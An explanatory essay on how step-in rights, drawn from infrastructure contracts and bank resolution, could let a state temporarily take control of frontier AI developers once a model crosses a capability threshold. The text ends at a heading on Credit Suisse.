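# Step-in rights and capability-triggered state control of AI developers

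## What would it mean for a state to step in at an AI developer?

A step-in right is a right, agreed or legislated in advance, to temporarily take over running an operation when a stated event occurs. Public authorities hold such rights over some of the private companies that run roads or railways under contract, and bank regulators hold a similar power over failing banks. The authority runs the operation without buying the company. Once the trouble has passed, it returns the operation to the owner or passes it to a successor, on conditions set beforehand. This stage is called step-out.

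The same device could in principle apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The trigger, the event that permits or requires the state to act, may be a default for a road operator or a shortage of capital for a bank. For a frontier developer, it could instead be a finding about what a new model can do, for instance that it can break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a pathogen. A level of ability set as a trigger is called a capability threshold.

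*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the US government should have authority to block training runs and releases. It also reports no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for oversight. Blocking a release involves far less control than running the company, but people often conflate the two in public debate.

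### What a frontier developer holds

Controlling a frontier developer means controlling the model weights, the computing power, the staff, and the services through which businesses, government agencies and the public use the models every day. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and a thief can copy the weights without removing the originals. The computing power is in data centers, many of which belong to cloud companies such as Amazon. The staff know things that aren't written down, such as why a training run went wrong or which safeguards are brittle.

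Buying shares in a developer would not directly give the state any of these, and the state can obtain most of them without doing so. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the companies would no longer be frontier developers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

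According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026), China already controls its AI companies without owning them. Beijing steers them through model registration, procurement, allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, so it has little need to seize them. A nationalized lab could also fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computers, because officials can copy a lab's weights but not its research team.

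### Where the idea of graduated control came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought state control of AI developers into debate in 2024 with *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.) He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government into which the labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). He did not expect literal nationalization.

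Aschenbrenner's reasons were mostly about security and command. He argued that a private company cannot keep its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. He also argued that companies in a race will not slow down for safety unless all of them are forced to. If the government is going to get involved anyway, he added, it should do so early, because at the last minute it will find chaos and weights that spies have already stolen. That argument for planning ahead holds up even if his dates are wrong. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's audit of his predictions, reported that as of May 2026 the labs had not merged and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for any such project. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 and beyond, so the verdict is provisional.

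In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected "soft nationalization" rather than a consolidated project. The government would pull one policy lever after another as its security worries grew, and stop when it had enough control. They listed thirteen sets of levers, from reporting duties to a full buyout. They thought total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control, was unlikely for practical reasons. The parent companies of several labs are each worth more than $1 trillion, the labs are hard to disentangle from the rest of the business, and policymakers would fear losing the American lead.

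A commenter beneath the essay objected that legal and financial obstacles would not stop a government that was frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). One of the essay's two writers replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. If the state can already decide who gets access to a hacking model, it is unclear what owning the developer would add. A panicked government might still take everything, but anyone who thinks ownership is necessary has to explain why control would not be enough.

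The term "soft nationalization" covers almost anything. The Cairo Review analysis is more precise, dividing nationalization into custody (who holds the weights), release authority (who decides whether a model is released), access controls (who may use it and on what terms) and ultimate decision rights (who has the last word when these conflict).

Events of 2026 show that the four can be held separately. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from the general public and kept custody of it, while the National Security Agency reportedly had access and used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. When Washington temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version, in June, it exercised release authority but left the weights where they were. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over whether a supplier may rule out lawful military uses was about decision rights.

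### The escalation ladder

The state measures under discussion form an escalation ladder, in which measures are ordered roughly by severity and each has its own trigger. The precedents in the last column come from Cheng and Katzke's list.

| Rung | What the state decides | What the company decides | What the owners keep | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Which facts the company must disclose, such as large training runs, test results and incidents | Whether to train and whether to release | Shares, profits and control | Suspicious activity reports |
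| Test before release | Which tests a model must pass, and whether it has passed | What to build and when to submit it | Shares and profits, with release dates in the regulator's hands | US drug approval |
| Suspend a model | Whether one model stays in use or in training | Everything about its other models | Shares, minus the income from that model | Circuit breakers on stock exchanges |
| Supervise on site | What resident inspectors may see, and which steps need their consent | Daily management, within those limits | Shares and profits, with less freedom for managers | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
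| Operate temporarily | Who runs the operation, who can reach the weights, whether training goes on | Nothing about the operation, though it can challenge the takeover | Title to the company and a claim to its return on stated conditions | Nearest case: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Own | Everything | Nothing | The purchase price or compensation | Conrail, 1976 |

The order is not strict. A company might well prefer on-site inspectors to losing its best-selling model, and a government can use several of these measures at once.

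The fifth rung, at which the government runs a lab for a while and then gives it back, is missing from the Cairo Review's forecast. The Cairo Review expects the United States to escalate through visibility, then conditional permission, then "operational integration" (classified development work, secure facilities, priority access to chips and power). It expects hard nationalization to become a serious option only if those stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis strikes. Cheng and Katzke come closer to describing the fifth rung, with joint management committees, board seats and government-appointed executives, but they attach no time limit or terms of return to any of these. A takeover without an agreed exit can turn into something close to ownership simply because nobody ends it. In the precedent they cite, a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and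 Freddie Mac in 2008 and still had it when they wrote, sixteen years later.

### How a step-in differs from its neighbors

Nationalization transfers the company to the state. In the most drastic scenario in *Soft Nationalization*, the US government in 2035 buys out a biotech start-up whose virus-modeling software makes bioweapons easy to design. Shareholders receive the current valuation, the staff move into a national agency, the state takes the intellectual property, and private research of the same kind becomes illegal. This transfer is permanent, whereas after a step-in the shareholders keep their shares and the government must return the company to them.

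That is better for the owners but makes the plan harder to draft. A contractor can cure a default on a road project, but a model that can design a pathogen this year will still be able to do so next year, so step-out cannot wait for the capability to go away. It would have to depend instead on conditions such as proven safeguards, secure storage of the weights, or defenses good enough that the capability matters less.

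An order to stop is much simpler than a step-in because it requires no public managers. If the danger lies in releasing a model or training it further, stopping is probably enough. But a shutdown order alone also leaves the weights on the company's servers, cuts off customers (some of them government agencies), and gives staff strong reason to leave. A step-in is worth the trouble only when something has to keep going, such as security for the weights, a service that hospitals rely on, or safety work that only the people who built the model can do.

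A minority stake is different again, and it was the version that politicians and companies were discussing in 2026. OpenAI reportedly talked about giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have 50 percent, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him he accepted the principle but not the figure. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues for small, non-voting holdings, kept in a separate public fund away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Such a stake pays the state when the company does well but gives it no say over whether a model is released. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, gives the state a good deal of control but hardly any money.

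Kalash worries that a state with shares in an AI company will be slow to investigate it. This worry is fair, and it applies more strongly to larger stakes. He also makes a less noticed suggestion, that governments supporting a developer with money or computing power should negotiate continuity obligations for critical public services and escrow (deposit with a third party) of safety documentation or essential model infrastructure. Those terms would prepare a state for a step-in better than any shareholding would.

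### Who wants what

There are two arguments for outright public ownership, each based on a different fear. One is that AI is dangerous. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

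In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the state step in only if the two companies fail financially. This trigger is more like a bank failure than a capability threshold. Research would then go to something like the national laboratories, and the data centers would become regulated utilities. Schneier and Sanders would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because the state could end up with the weights but without the people who understand them.

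Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, rejects all of these forms of state control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats full ownership and "soft" forms such as equity partnerships as the same mistake, because under both, officials choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He argues that markets discover this by trial and error, and that broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations can deal with the risks. His argument is strongest against permanent arrangements. Taking over one company for a few months would displace much less of the market, though anyone who shares Thierer's outlook will doubt that the takeover would end that soon.

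The people who run the companies are harder to place. In March 2026 Futurism reported Altman's remark that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this seemed unlikely on the current trajectory. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, head of the defense contractor Palantir, had been warning fellow executives for months that nationalization was coming. By November 30 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were asking for shared limits, under which labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's parallel plan as "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that large firms can absorb but small ones cannot. The executives and their critics are therefore arguing about the second and third rungs, while Ackerman,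 Schneier and Thierer argue mainly about the sixth and hardly anyone argues about the fifth.

### What the case for a step-in right depends on

Whether such a right could work at a frontier developer depends on what triggers it, how companies respond to the trigger, and whether the government would carry out the plan.

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control: a model that crosses a recognized threshold in areas such as hacking or biology, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Testing a model could establish only the first. If a step-in right depended on capability alone, the government would have to improvise in the other three cases.

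Companies will plan around the trigger. If it applies at release, a developer can keep its strongest model in-house and use it there. This is plausible because many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei's proposal for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help develop the next one is meant to cover that internal use.

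A government may also decide not to carry out its plan to step in. It would have to take over a company whose models its own agencies use, at great expense and with a real chance of breaking something. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a threat worth making today may not be worth carrying out later. If developers and their investors expect the government to back down, they have little reason to change what they do beforehand.

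## How do step-in rights work in infrastructure contracts?

Step-in rights are common in public-private partnerships (PPPs), long-term contracts under which a private company builds and runs a public facility such as a hospital, a prison or a road. In the British version, the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a public authority pays the company a regular fee called the unitary charge. The company borrows money for construction and hires subcontractors to do most of the work. England has 527 PFI contracts, according to the web page for HM Treasury's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress*. Most PFI contracts include a step-in mechanism, according to *Managing PFI contractor liquidation*, a guide for public authorities by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

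The standard wording is in HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007), which let authorities change the step-in clause only where its notes allowed. HM Treasury's *PF2* (2012) set new guidance for later deals, but many contracts on the older terms are still running.

### What the clause contains

The authority may step in if it reasonably believes that it needs to act because of a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment, or to discharge a statutory duty. It may do so even if the company has done nothing wrong, but it never has to. Other grounds may matter in some projects, such as those involving national security. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) adds that the authority should act only where it reasonably believes that it, or a contractor it appoints, is better placed than the company to deal with the problem.

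French and Dutch contracts set a narrower trigger, allowing step-in only after the company has broken its obligations, sometimes because legislation already covers other emergencies. The right can also depend on the phase of the project. On a French motorway, the authority can step in during construction if completion is late, but not once the road is open. In a French prison, it can step in only during operation.

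The authority must tell the company in writing what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to need. It must also explain, as far as practicable, how this will affect the company's work. In an emergency, the World Bank would let the authority act first and send the notice as soon as it can.

The authority may take over part or all of the service. It may do what it announced in the notice and anything else it reasonably believes is necessary as a result. The company must give reasonable assistance but no longer has to perform the obligations the authority has taken over. In some Australian states, the company also appoints the authority as its attorney, with full power to exercise the step-in rights.

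HM Treasury distinguishes step-in rights from a right of access, which lets officials enter the site to inspect the work and check performance. A right of access is closer to the resident inspectors on the fourth rung of the escalation ladder.

**Time limit.** The Treasury's clause sets no maximum duration for a step-in, but the authority gives its own estimate in the notice. The World Bank expects a step-in to last from hours to weeks, and occasionally longer. If a step-in has no foreseeable end, it suggests ending the contract instead. French contracts sometimes set a limit, such as six months, and may let the authority terminate the contract after six to twelve months of step-in.

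If the authority steps in when the company is not in breach, it must run the service in line with good industry practice and compensate the company for the effects of any failure to do so. The Treasury offers no such indemnity when the company is in breach. In some EU countries and in Australia, an authority that steps in after a breach may accept liability only for fraud, bad faith, or gross negligence in an emergency.

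The authority may also fix a fault in a way the company would not have chosen, making the building harder to maintain for years. The World Bank's general rule is that the company bears this risk if its default caused the step-in, and the authority bears it if the company was not responsible.

The Treasury's 2007 clause has no paragraph on step-out, the process by which a step-in ends. The Ministry of Defence (2011) gave step-out a separate clause in its standard contract. Isle of Wight Council's *Highways PFI Project Agreement* also has a step-out provision, which applies once the authority has finished its work or the event that caused the step-in is over. The World Bank would let the authority leave at any time on reasonable notice. Such provisions are usually adequate for a road or a boiler, because it is easy to tell when either works again.

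A country can also put the basic power in its PPP law and leave the details to each contract. UNCITRAL (2020), the UN's commission on trade law, wrote model provisions for this purpose. A draft of them, *Contents and implementation of the concession*, lists matters for the contract to cover, including the authority's right to monitor the company and take other "reasonable actions" over the facility.

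### An example: unsafe water in a hospital

Suppose that a PFI company runs a hospital for a charge of £1 million a month, and that tests find Legionella, a bacterium that can cause fatal pneumonia, in the hot water. (The figures here are invented, but the rules are the Treasury's.)

If poor maintenance caused the contamination, the hospital authority reports the breach and gives the company the agreed time to fix it. The company fails to do so, and the authority serves notice that it will take over the water system on Monday, for about two months, to protect patients. It brings in its own engineers and spends £300,000. Meanwhile, the company still runs the heating and cleaning, and loses part of its fee if that work falls below standard.

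| Over the two months | Company at fault | Company not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Normal charge | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Deduction for the authority's costs | £300,000 | None |
| Company receives | £1,700,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Authority spends in total | £2,000,000 | £2,300,000 |

If the company is at fault, it pays for the repair, and the authority spends the same as if the hospital's water had been clean. If the company is not at fault, perhaps because the contamination came in through the public supply, the authority pays the company's full fee, the cost of the repair, and any extra costs the company incurs by helping.

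The World Bank would also deduct whatever the company saved by not running the water system. It offers a harsher option in which a company at fault receives nothing for the part it failed to run. Under the Dutch model, the company pays the authority's costs plus a surcharge.

Once the water passes its tests, the authority gives notice and hands the system back. If the company still has not corrected its breach, the authority can move to end the whole contract, but it then has to deal with the company's lenders.

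### Why lenders have a step-in right of their own

The banks that paid for the hospital have lent against the future charge. If the authority ends the contract, the charge stops, and the banks typically cannot sell the building. They are left with the company's bank accounts and any claims it has against its subcontractors, which often won't cover the loan. So they want a chance to rescue the contract before the authority ends it, and they get one through a direct agreement, a contract between the authority, the company and an agent for the lenders.

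Under HM Treasury's terms, lenders get 120 days' warning of a termination during construction and 90 days' once the service is running. Within 30 days of the warning, the authority must tell them what the company owes and which obligations it has not met. The lenders can then pay those debts and appoint a representative, who shares the company's rights under the contract and tries to fix its failures.

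During the operating phase, the authority cannot terminate the contract over old breaches while the representative is making a reasonable effort, but it can terminate over new ones. The lenders can transfer the contract to another company that the authority approves. They can also withdraw on 30 days' notice without further liability, and the authority can then terminate.

According to NISTA's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), a guide from the UK's infrastructure authority, the public body then has perhaps 15 days after termination to decide whether to take over the project company's contracts with its service providers. If it does not, those contracts should end too, and the public body must sign new ones or run the services itself.

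Lenders get the first attempt at saving a failing company, but the authority can act at once in an emergency, such as dirty water. HM Treasury tells authorities to keep the right to enter the site and make urgent repairs while the lenders decide what to do. In some Australian states, the lenders agree that the authority's step-in takes priority over their own right to enforce the loan.

Lenders also influence whether the authority gets a step-in right. They worry that officials will run the project badly and damage the income that repays the loan. The World Bank warns that lenders may accept the right only where the authority has experience running such a service, or where someone guarantees to cover their losses.

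The World Bank's guidance covered lenders' step-in rights in 2017 but had no chapter on the authority's step-in rights until 2019. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Summary Comments on the World Bank Group’s 2017 Guidance* (2017) argued that the 2017 edition put a disproportionate share of the risk on governments.

### How often governments use these powers

Public bodies seem to use step-in rights much less often than they negotiate them. NISTA reports that authorities are often unable or unwilling to take over a failed company's service contracts, although it does not count the cases. An authority that takes over these contracts becomes liable for whatever the company already owes its subcontractors. The lenders' prior rights may also stop the authority from acting when it needs to. Some authorities consider paying the subcontractors directly instead, but they may not get that money back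 if the contract ends.

Insolvency makes matters worse. *Part 3* of the same guidance warns that when a project company is insolvent, lenders and insolvency practitioners can take its cash, including money meant for the people providing the service. These warnings are about failing companies. A short emergency repair, like the one in the hospital example, is simpler and may attract little attention.

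The best-known British takeovers, on the East Coast rail line between London and Edinburgh, relied on a statute rather than a PFI clause. The Railways Act 1993 requires the government to keep passenger services running when a private franchise collapses, which it does through a publicly owned company known as the operator of last resort.

In 2009 National Express refused to put more money into its East Coast franchise, for which it had promised the government about £1.4 billion. A state company took over that November and ran the trains until a joint venture of Stagecoach and Virgin began a new franchise in March 2015. The joint venture had also expected too much revenue, and in June 2018 a second state company, London North Eastern Railway, replaced it. The state kept running the line, and in 2024 Parliament made public operation the default for passenger trains as the remaining franchises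 ended.

Trains kept running both times, so the model works in that sense. But the government ended the franchises instead of suspending them, and the first period of public operation lasted more than five years. The takeover was also unusually easy because the operator leased its trains, did not own the track, and employed staff who could mostly keep the same jobs under a new employer.

### Australia's statutory version

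A government can also take this kind of power by law, over companies it has no contract with. Australia did so in 2021, when it amended its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. The Act covers sectors such as electricity, water, banking, and data storage and processing. During a serious cyber incident, the government can demand information from a company and direct it to take specific steps. As a last resort, it can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene in the company's computers by examining and altering systems or installing software.

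The government can intervene only if the incident affects a critical asset and creates a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. There must be no other regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response. The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the intervention must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The home affairs minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

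Microsoft and several technology trade bodies objected while the bill was before Parliament. They argued that officials who did not know a company's network could make an incident worse, particularly in a cloud service with many customers. They also wanted more independent oversight and feared that less scrupulous governments would copy the law. The technical objection seems to me to apply to both sides, since a company that has lost control of its network may be no better informed than the agency.

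By the end of 2024 the government had not publicly reported using the intervention power. This may be because companies cooperate knowing the power exists, or because the conditions for using it are too strict for it to matter.

### A trigger that responds to success

A PFI company usually exists to carry out a single contract with the state, but frontier developers have many customers and do most of their work outside any government contract. Even if they signed one, the standard step-in clause would need a lot of rewriting. HM Treasury did not intend its 2007 guidance to apply to IT projects.

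Infrastructure step-ins mostly follow a failure, such as unsafe water or an operator running out of money. A developer, by contrast, would cross a capability threshold by building what it set out to build. The nearest match in the Treasury's clause is the no-fault version, which requires a serious risk but no breach. On those terms, the state would have to pay the developer as if business had carried on normally. For a project that earns its income from users, the World Bank suggests basing the payment on the original forecast or on revenue before the step-in. Either method would be hard to apply to a company whose sales are changing quickly.

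The World Bank's test of who is better placed to act is a bigger problem for step-in triggered by a capability. After a failure, there is some reason to think that another operator would do better, but a developer that has just trained a powerful model has shown that it is good at training models. The state might be better at protecting the weights from foreign spies, or at deciding who should have access to a dangerous capability, but probably not at running the research. The World Bank also advises that step-in may be unsuitable where the authority lacks operating expertise and cannot hire contractors who have it. Most governments are in that position with frontier AI, which is a reason to limit step-in to security and access.

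A contract could avoid part of the problem by making missing safeguards the trigger. The developer would promise to have certain safeguards in place before its model crossed a threshold, and crossing it without them would be a breach. The developer could then fix the breach, the state would know when to leave, and the fault rules on payment would make sense. This is close to the shared limits that Altman and Brockman asked for. The clause would still need a no-fault trigger for cases where the developer kept every promise and the model turned out to be dangerous anyway.

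Step-in is also harder with a developer than with a road because model weights can be copied. When an authority takes over a developer, there may be other copies on a cloud company's servers or in a thief's hands. If the developer has already published the weights, stepping in will not get them back. The owners, meanwhile, worry that officials will keep a copy after step-out, so the contract would have to require deletion and let someone check it.

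For PFI contracts, the Treasury wanted an independent party to hold the source code of important software in escrow, so that the authority could use it immediately after taking over. This does little harm when the software is a hospital's booking system, but an extra copy of a frontier model's weights gives spies another place to steal them from. It might be safer to put only the documentation in escrow.

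### Where a clause could go

Procurement is the easiest place to introduce step-in rights for AI, because government agencies already buy AI services. An agency could ask for the right to keep its own service running if the supplier failed or withdrew. It would have much less success using that contract to control what the supplier trains for everyone else, because a developer that disliked the terms could turn down the work.

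Contracts for computing power would reach further. A government that provides land, electricity or chips could ask for a step-in right in return. This would build on Kalash's proposal for continuity obligations. The cloud provider would need to be part of the arrangement. The World Bank advises that a PPP company's other contracts should recognize the authority's step-in right, and a developer's most important such contract is often with its cloud provider. Without a direct agreement, the provider might not know whose instructions to follow.

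The banks that finance data centers would probably want direct agreements too. The 90 days they usually get to act would be far too long if somebody were about to steal a model, so the state would need priority over them, as it has in a hospital emergency.

A licence condition could cover developers that sell nothing to the government and own their data centers. It would need legislation, and the Australian Act is a reasonable starting point because it keeps authorizations short and requires several ministers to agree. But that Act allows intervention only when a company cannot or will not deal with the incident itself. A developer whose model has just crossed a threshold may be willing to protect the model, and may be better at it than any government team, so this condition might not be met.

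## What do bank resolution and living wills offer as a model?

Bank regulators can take over a private company that has no contract with the state, and they have far more experience doing so than infrastructure authorities have with step-in clauses. More than 300 insured US banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

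Ordinary bankruptcy works badly for banks. A bankruptcy court stops creditors from collecting, often for months, while they and the company work out who gets what. A bank's main creditors are its depositors, who need their money to pay rent and wages. Depositors who expect this freeze will withdraw beforehand. The bank has lent out most of the deposits and cannot pay everyone at once, so a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

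Congress therefore keeps banks out of the ordinary bankruptcy system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures most deposits up to $250,000, also takes over banks that fail. In this process, called resolution, the FDIC keeps the bank's essential functions running while it sells or winds up the rest. It covers losses from a fund that banks pay into, so it has a reason to act while a failing bank still has some value left.

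### Prompt corrective action

Regulators do not always use the power to act early. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope of a recovery, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, rules under which what a regulator may or must do depends on the bank's capital.

Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Three of the ratios in the table compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio compares it with unweighted assets. Tier 1 is the higher-quality part of total capital. Common equity is the highest-quality part of tier 1 and consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. The figures come from FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), and OCC's *Prompt Corrective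 Action* (2013) sets the same figures for national banks.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would make the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some deposits that brokers bring in |
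| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or new management |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | Applies when tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less: FDIC approval for unusual transactions, then a receiver |

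A bank must meet all four thresholds to stay in one of the top two categories.

The regulator loses most of its discretion once a bank falls into the lowest capital category, "critically undercapitalized". Under the US Code (2020), it then has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action is better, for instance because a buyer is about to put in new money. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one.

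Under the last deadline, the regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average over the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception requires the heads of both agencies to certify that the bank is viable, and the bank must also have positive net worth, sustainable earnings, an improving capital position and a falling share of bad loans. Regulators can therefore delay for about a year, but they have to keep justifying the delay. If the bank's failure then costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must normally review how the regulators supervised it.

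Regulators can also act on judgment. After notice and a chance for a hearing, the FDIC can treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were one capital category lower, though not if that would put it in the bottom category. The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver on grounds other than capital, for example if a bank probably cannot pay its depositors, conceals its records, refuses an inspection or willfully violates a cease-and-desist order. The law permits a takeover in these cases but nearly requires one when a bank's capital falls to 2 percent of its assets.

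### Living wills

Prompt corrective action covers insured banks but not the holding companies that own them, some of which have hundreds of subsidiaries in dozens of countries. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest of these groups to write living wills, which are plans for their own rapid and orderly resolution. A group has to explain which of its businesses other people depend on, which subsidiaries share staff and computer systems, how much cash each subsidiary would need in a crisis, and what the group could sell. The plan must work under the ordinary Bankruptcy Code, without a government rescue.

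The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If both find that a plan is not credible, the group must fix it. If the group fails to, the regulators can impose tougher capital rules or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of the business.

In April 2016 the two agencies rejected five of the eight plans, from JP Morgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The ABA Banking Journal reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each failed with only one agency, so neither faced the penalties. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan, but it also had problems to address.

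The five banks received letters listing the problems with their plans and had until October 1 to fix them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), four did, but Wells Fargo did not. As a result, it could not set up new international banking units or buy nonbank subsidiaries for several months.

Regulators were evidently willing to reject plans from some of the country's most powerful companies, and most of those companies then improved their plans. Whether the improved plans would work is much less certain, because none of the eight groups has had to use one.

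### What happens in a takeover

A receiver immediately acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. The FDIC usually tries to close a bank on a Friday and sell its deposits and some of its assets over the weekend, so that the branches can open on Monday under a new owner. The old shareholders keep a claim on whatever remains after creditors are paid, which is often nothing. Receivership is not strictly a step-in, because the owners do not get the bank back. Conservatorship, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered in 2008, is closer.

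If the FDIC cannot find a buyer in time, it can set up and run a bridge bank that takes over the deposits and the useful assets. The old bank's shareholders and some of its debts stay behind in the receivership. A bridge bank can operate for two years, and the FDIC can extend that by up to three more. Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank lasted two weeks in March 2023 before First Citizens bought most of the business.

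Many contracts allow a party to terminate when the other becomes insolvent. A takeover would achieve little if everyone who did business with the bank could do this immediately, so US law temporarily stays that right. Parties to derivatives and similar financial contracts cannot use the receivership as grounds to terminate until 5 p.m. on the next business day, which gives the FDIC time to move the contracts to a sound bank. For most other contracts, the stay lasts 90 days in a receivership and 45 days in a conservatorship.

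A bridge bank may pay some creditors in full and leave others behind, so the law has to limit how badly the FDIC can treat the others. The usual rule is that no creditor should do worse than in liquidation. Suppose bondholders are owed $100 million and liquidating the bank would have brought them $40 million. If the resolution pays them $30 million, they are due another $10 million, but if it pays them $45 million, they are due nothing more. In the European Union, an independent valuer makes this comparison after the resolution. US law reaches a similar result by limiting each creditor's claim on the FDIC to what liquidation would have paid.

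### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing triggers

Prompt corrective action had its first big test in the 2008 financial crisis, and GAO found that it did not prevent widespread losses. Failures cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through the process for lack of capital caused a loss. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. The comparison leaves out banks that recovered. Regulators told GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

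The main problem was that capital usually falls only after bad loans, weak earnings and poor management have appeared, and by then the bank may be beyond saving. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. GAO found that measures of liquidity and asset quality predicted failure well, and recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted some change to the system. The regulators considered noncapital triggers but did not add them, as the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported after the next wave of failures.

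That wave began with Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors. At the end of 2022, its common equity ratio was about 15 percent, its total capital ratio about 16 percent and its leverage ratio about 8 percent, all far above the thresholds for a well-capitalized bank. But it had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and accounting rules let it leave about $15 billion of those losses out of its capital.

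On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when California's regulator closed the bank. It went from the top capital category to receivership in two days without ever triggering prompt corrective action.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished when the bank failed, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). GAO partly blamed the Fed's often vague procedures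 for escalating a concern to an enforcement action. By November 2024 the Fed had agreed to revise those procedures but had not done so, and GAO had asked Congress to consider requiring triggers for action based on measures other than a bank's capital.

The government then used the systemic risk exception, which Congress had also written in 1991. The FDIC must normally choose the resolution that costs its fund least, even if depositors above the insurance limit lose money. (Often they lose nothing, because the cheapest option is a sale to a bank that takes over all the deposits.) The exception lifts this rule if two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the treasury secretary, who must consult the president, agree that following it would endanger the financial system. They agreed on March 12, and the FDIC covered every deposit at both banks. It estimated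 the losses to its fund at $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank and $2.5 billion for Signature, according to GAO.

The exception helped stop the panic, but it also led large depositors to expect the same protection next time. Still, it followed a fixed procedure that specified in advance which officials had to approve it. The Swiss government had no such procedure when it needed one a week later.

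### Credit Suisse

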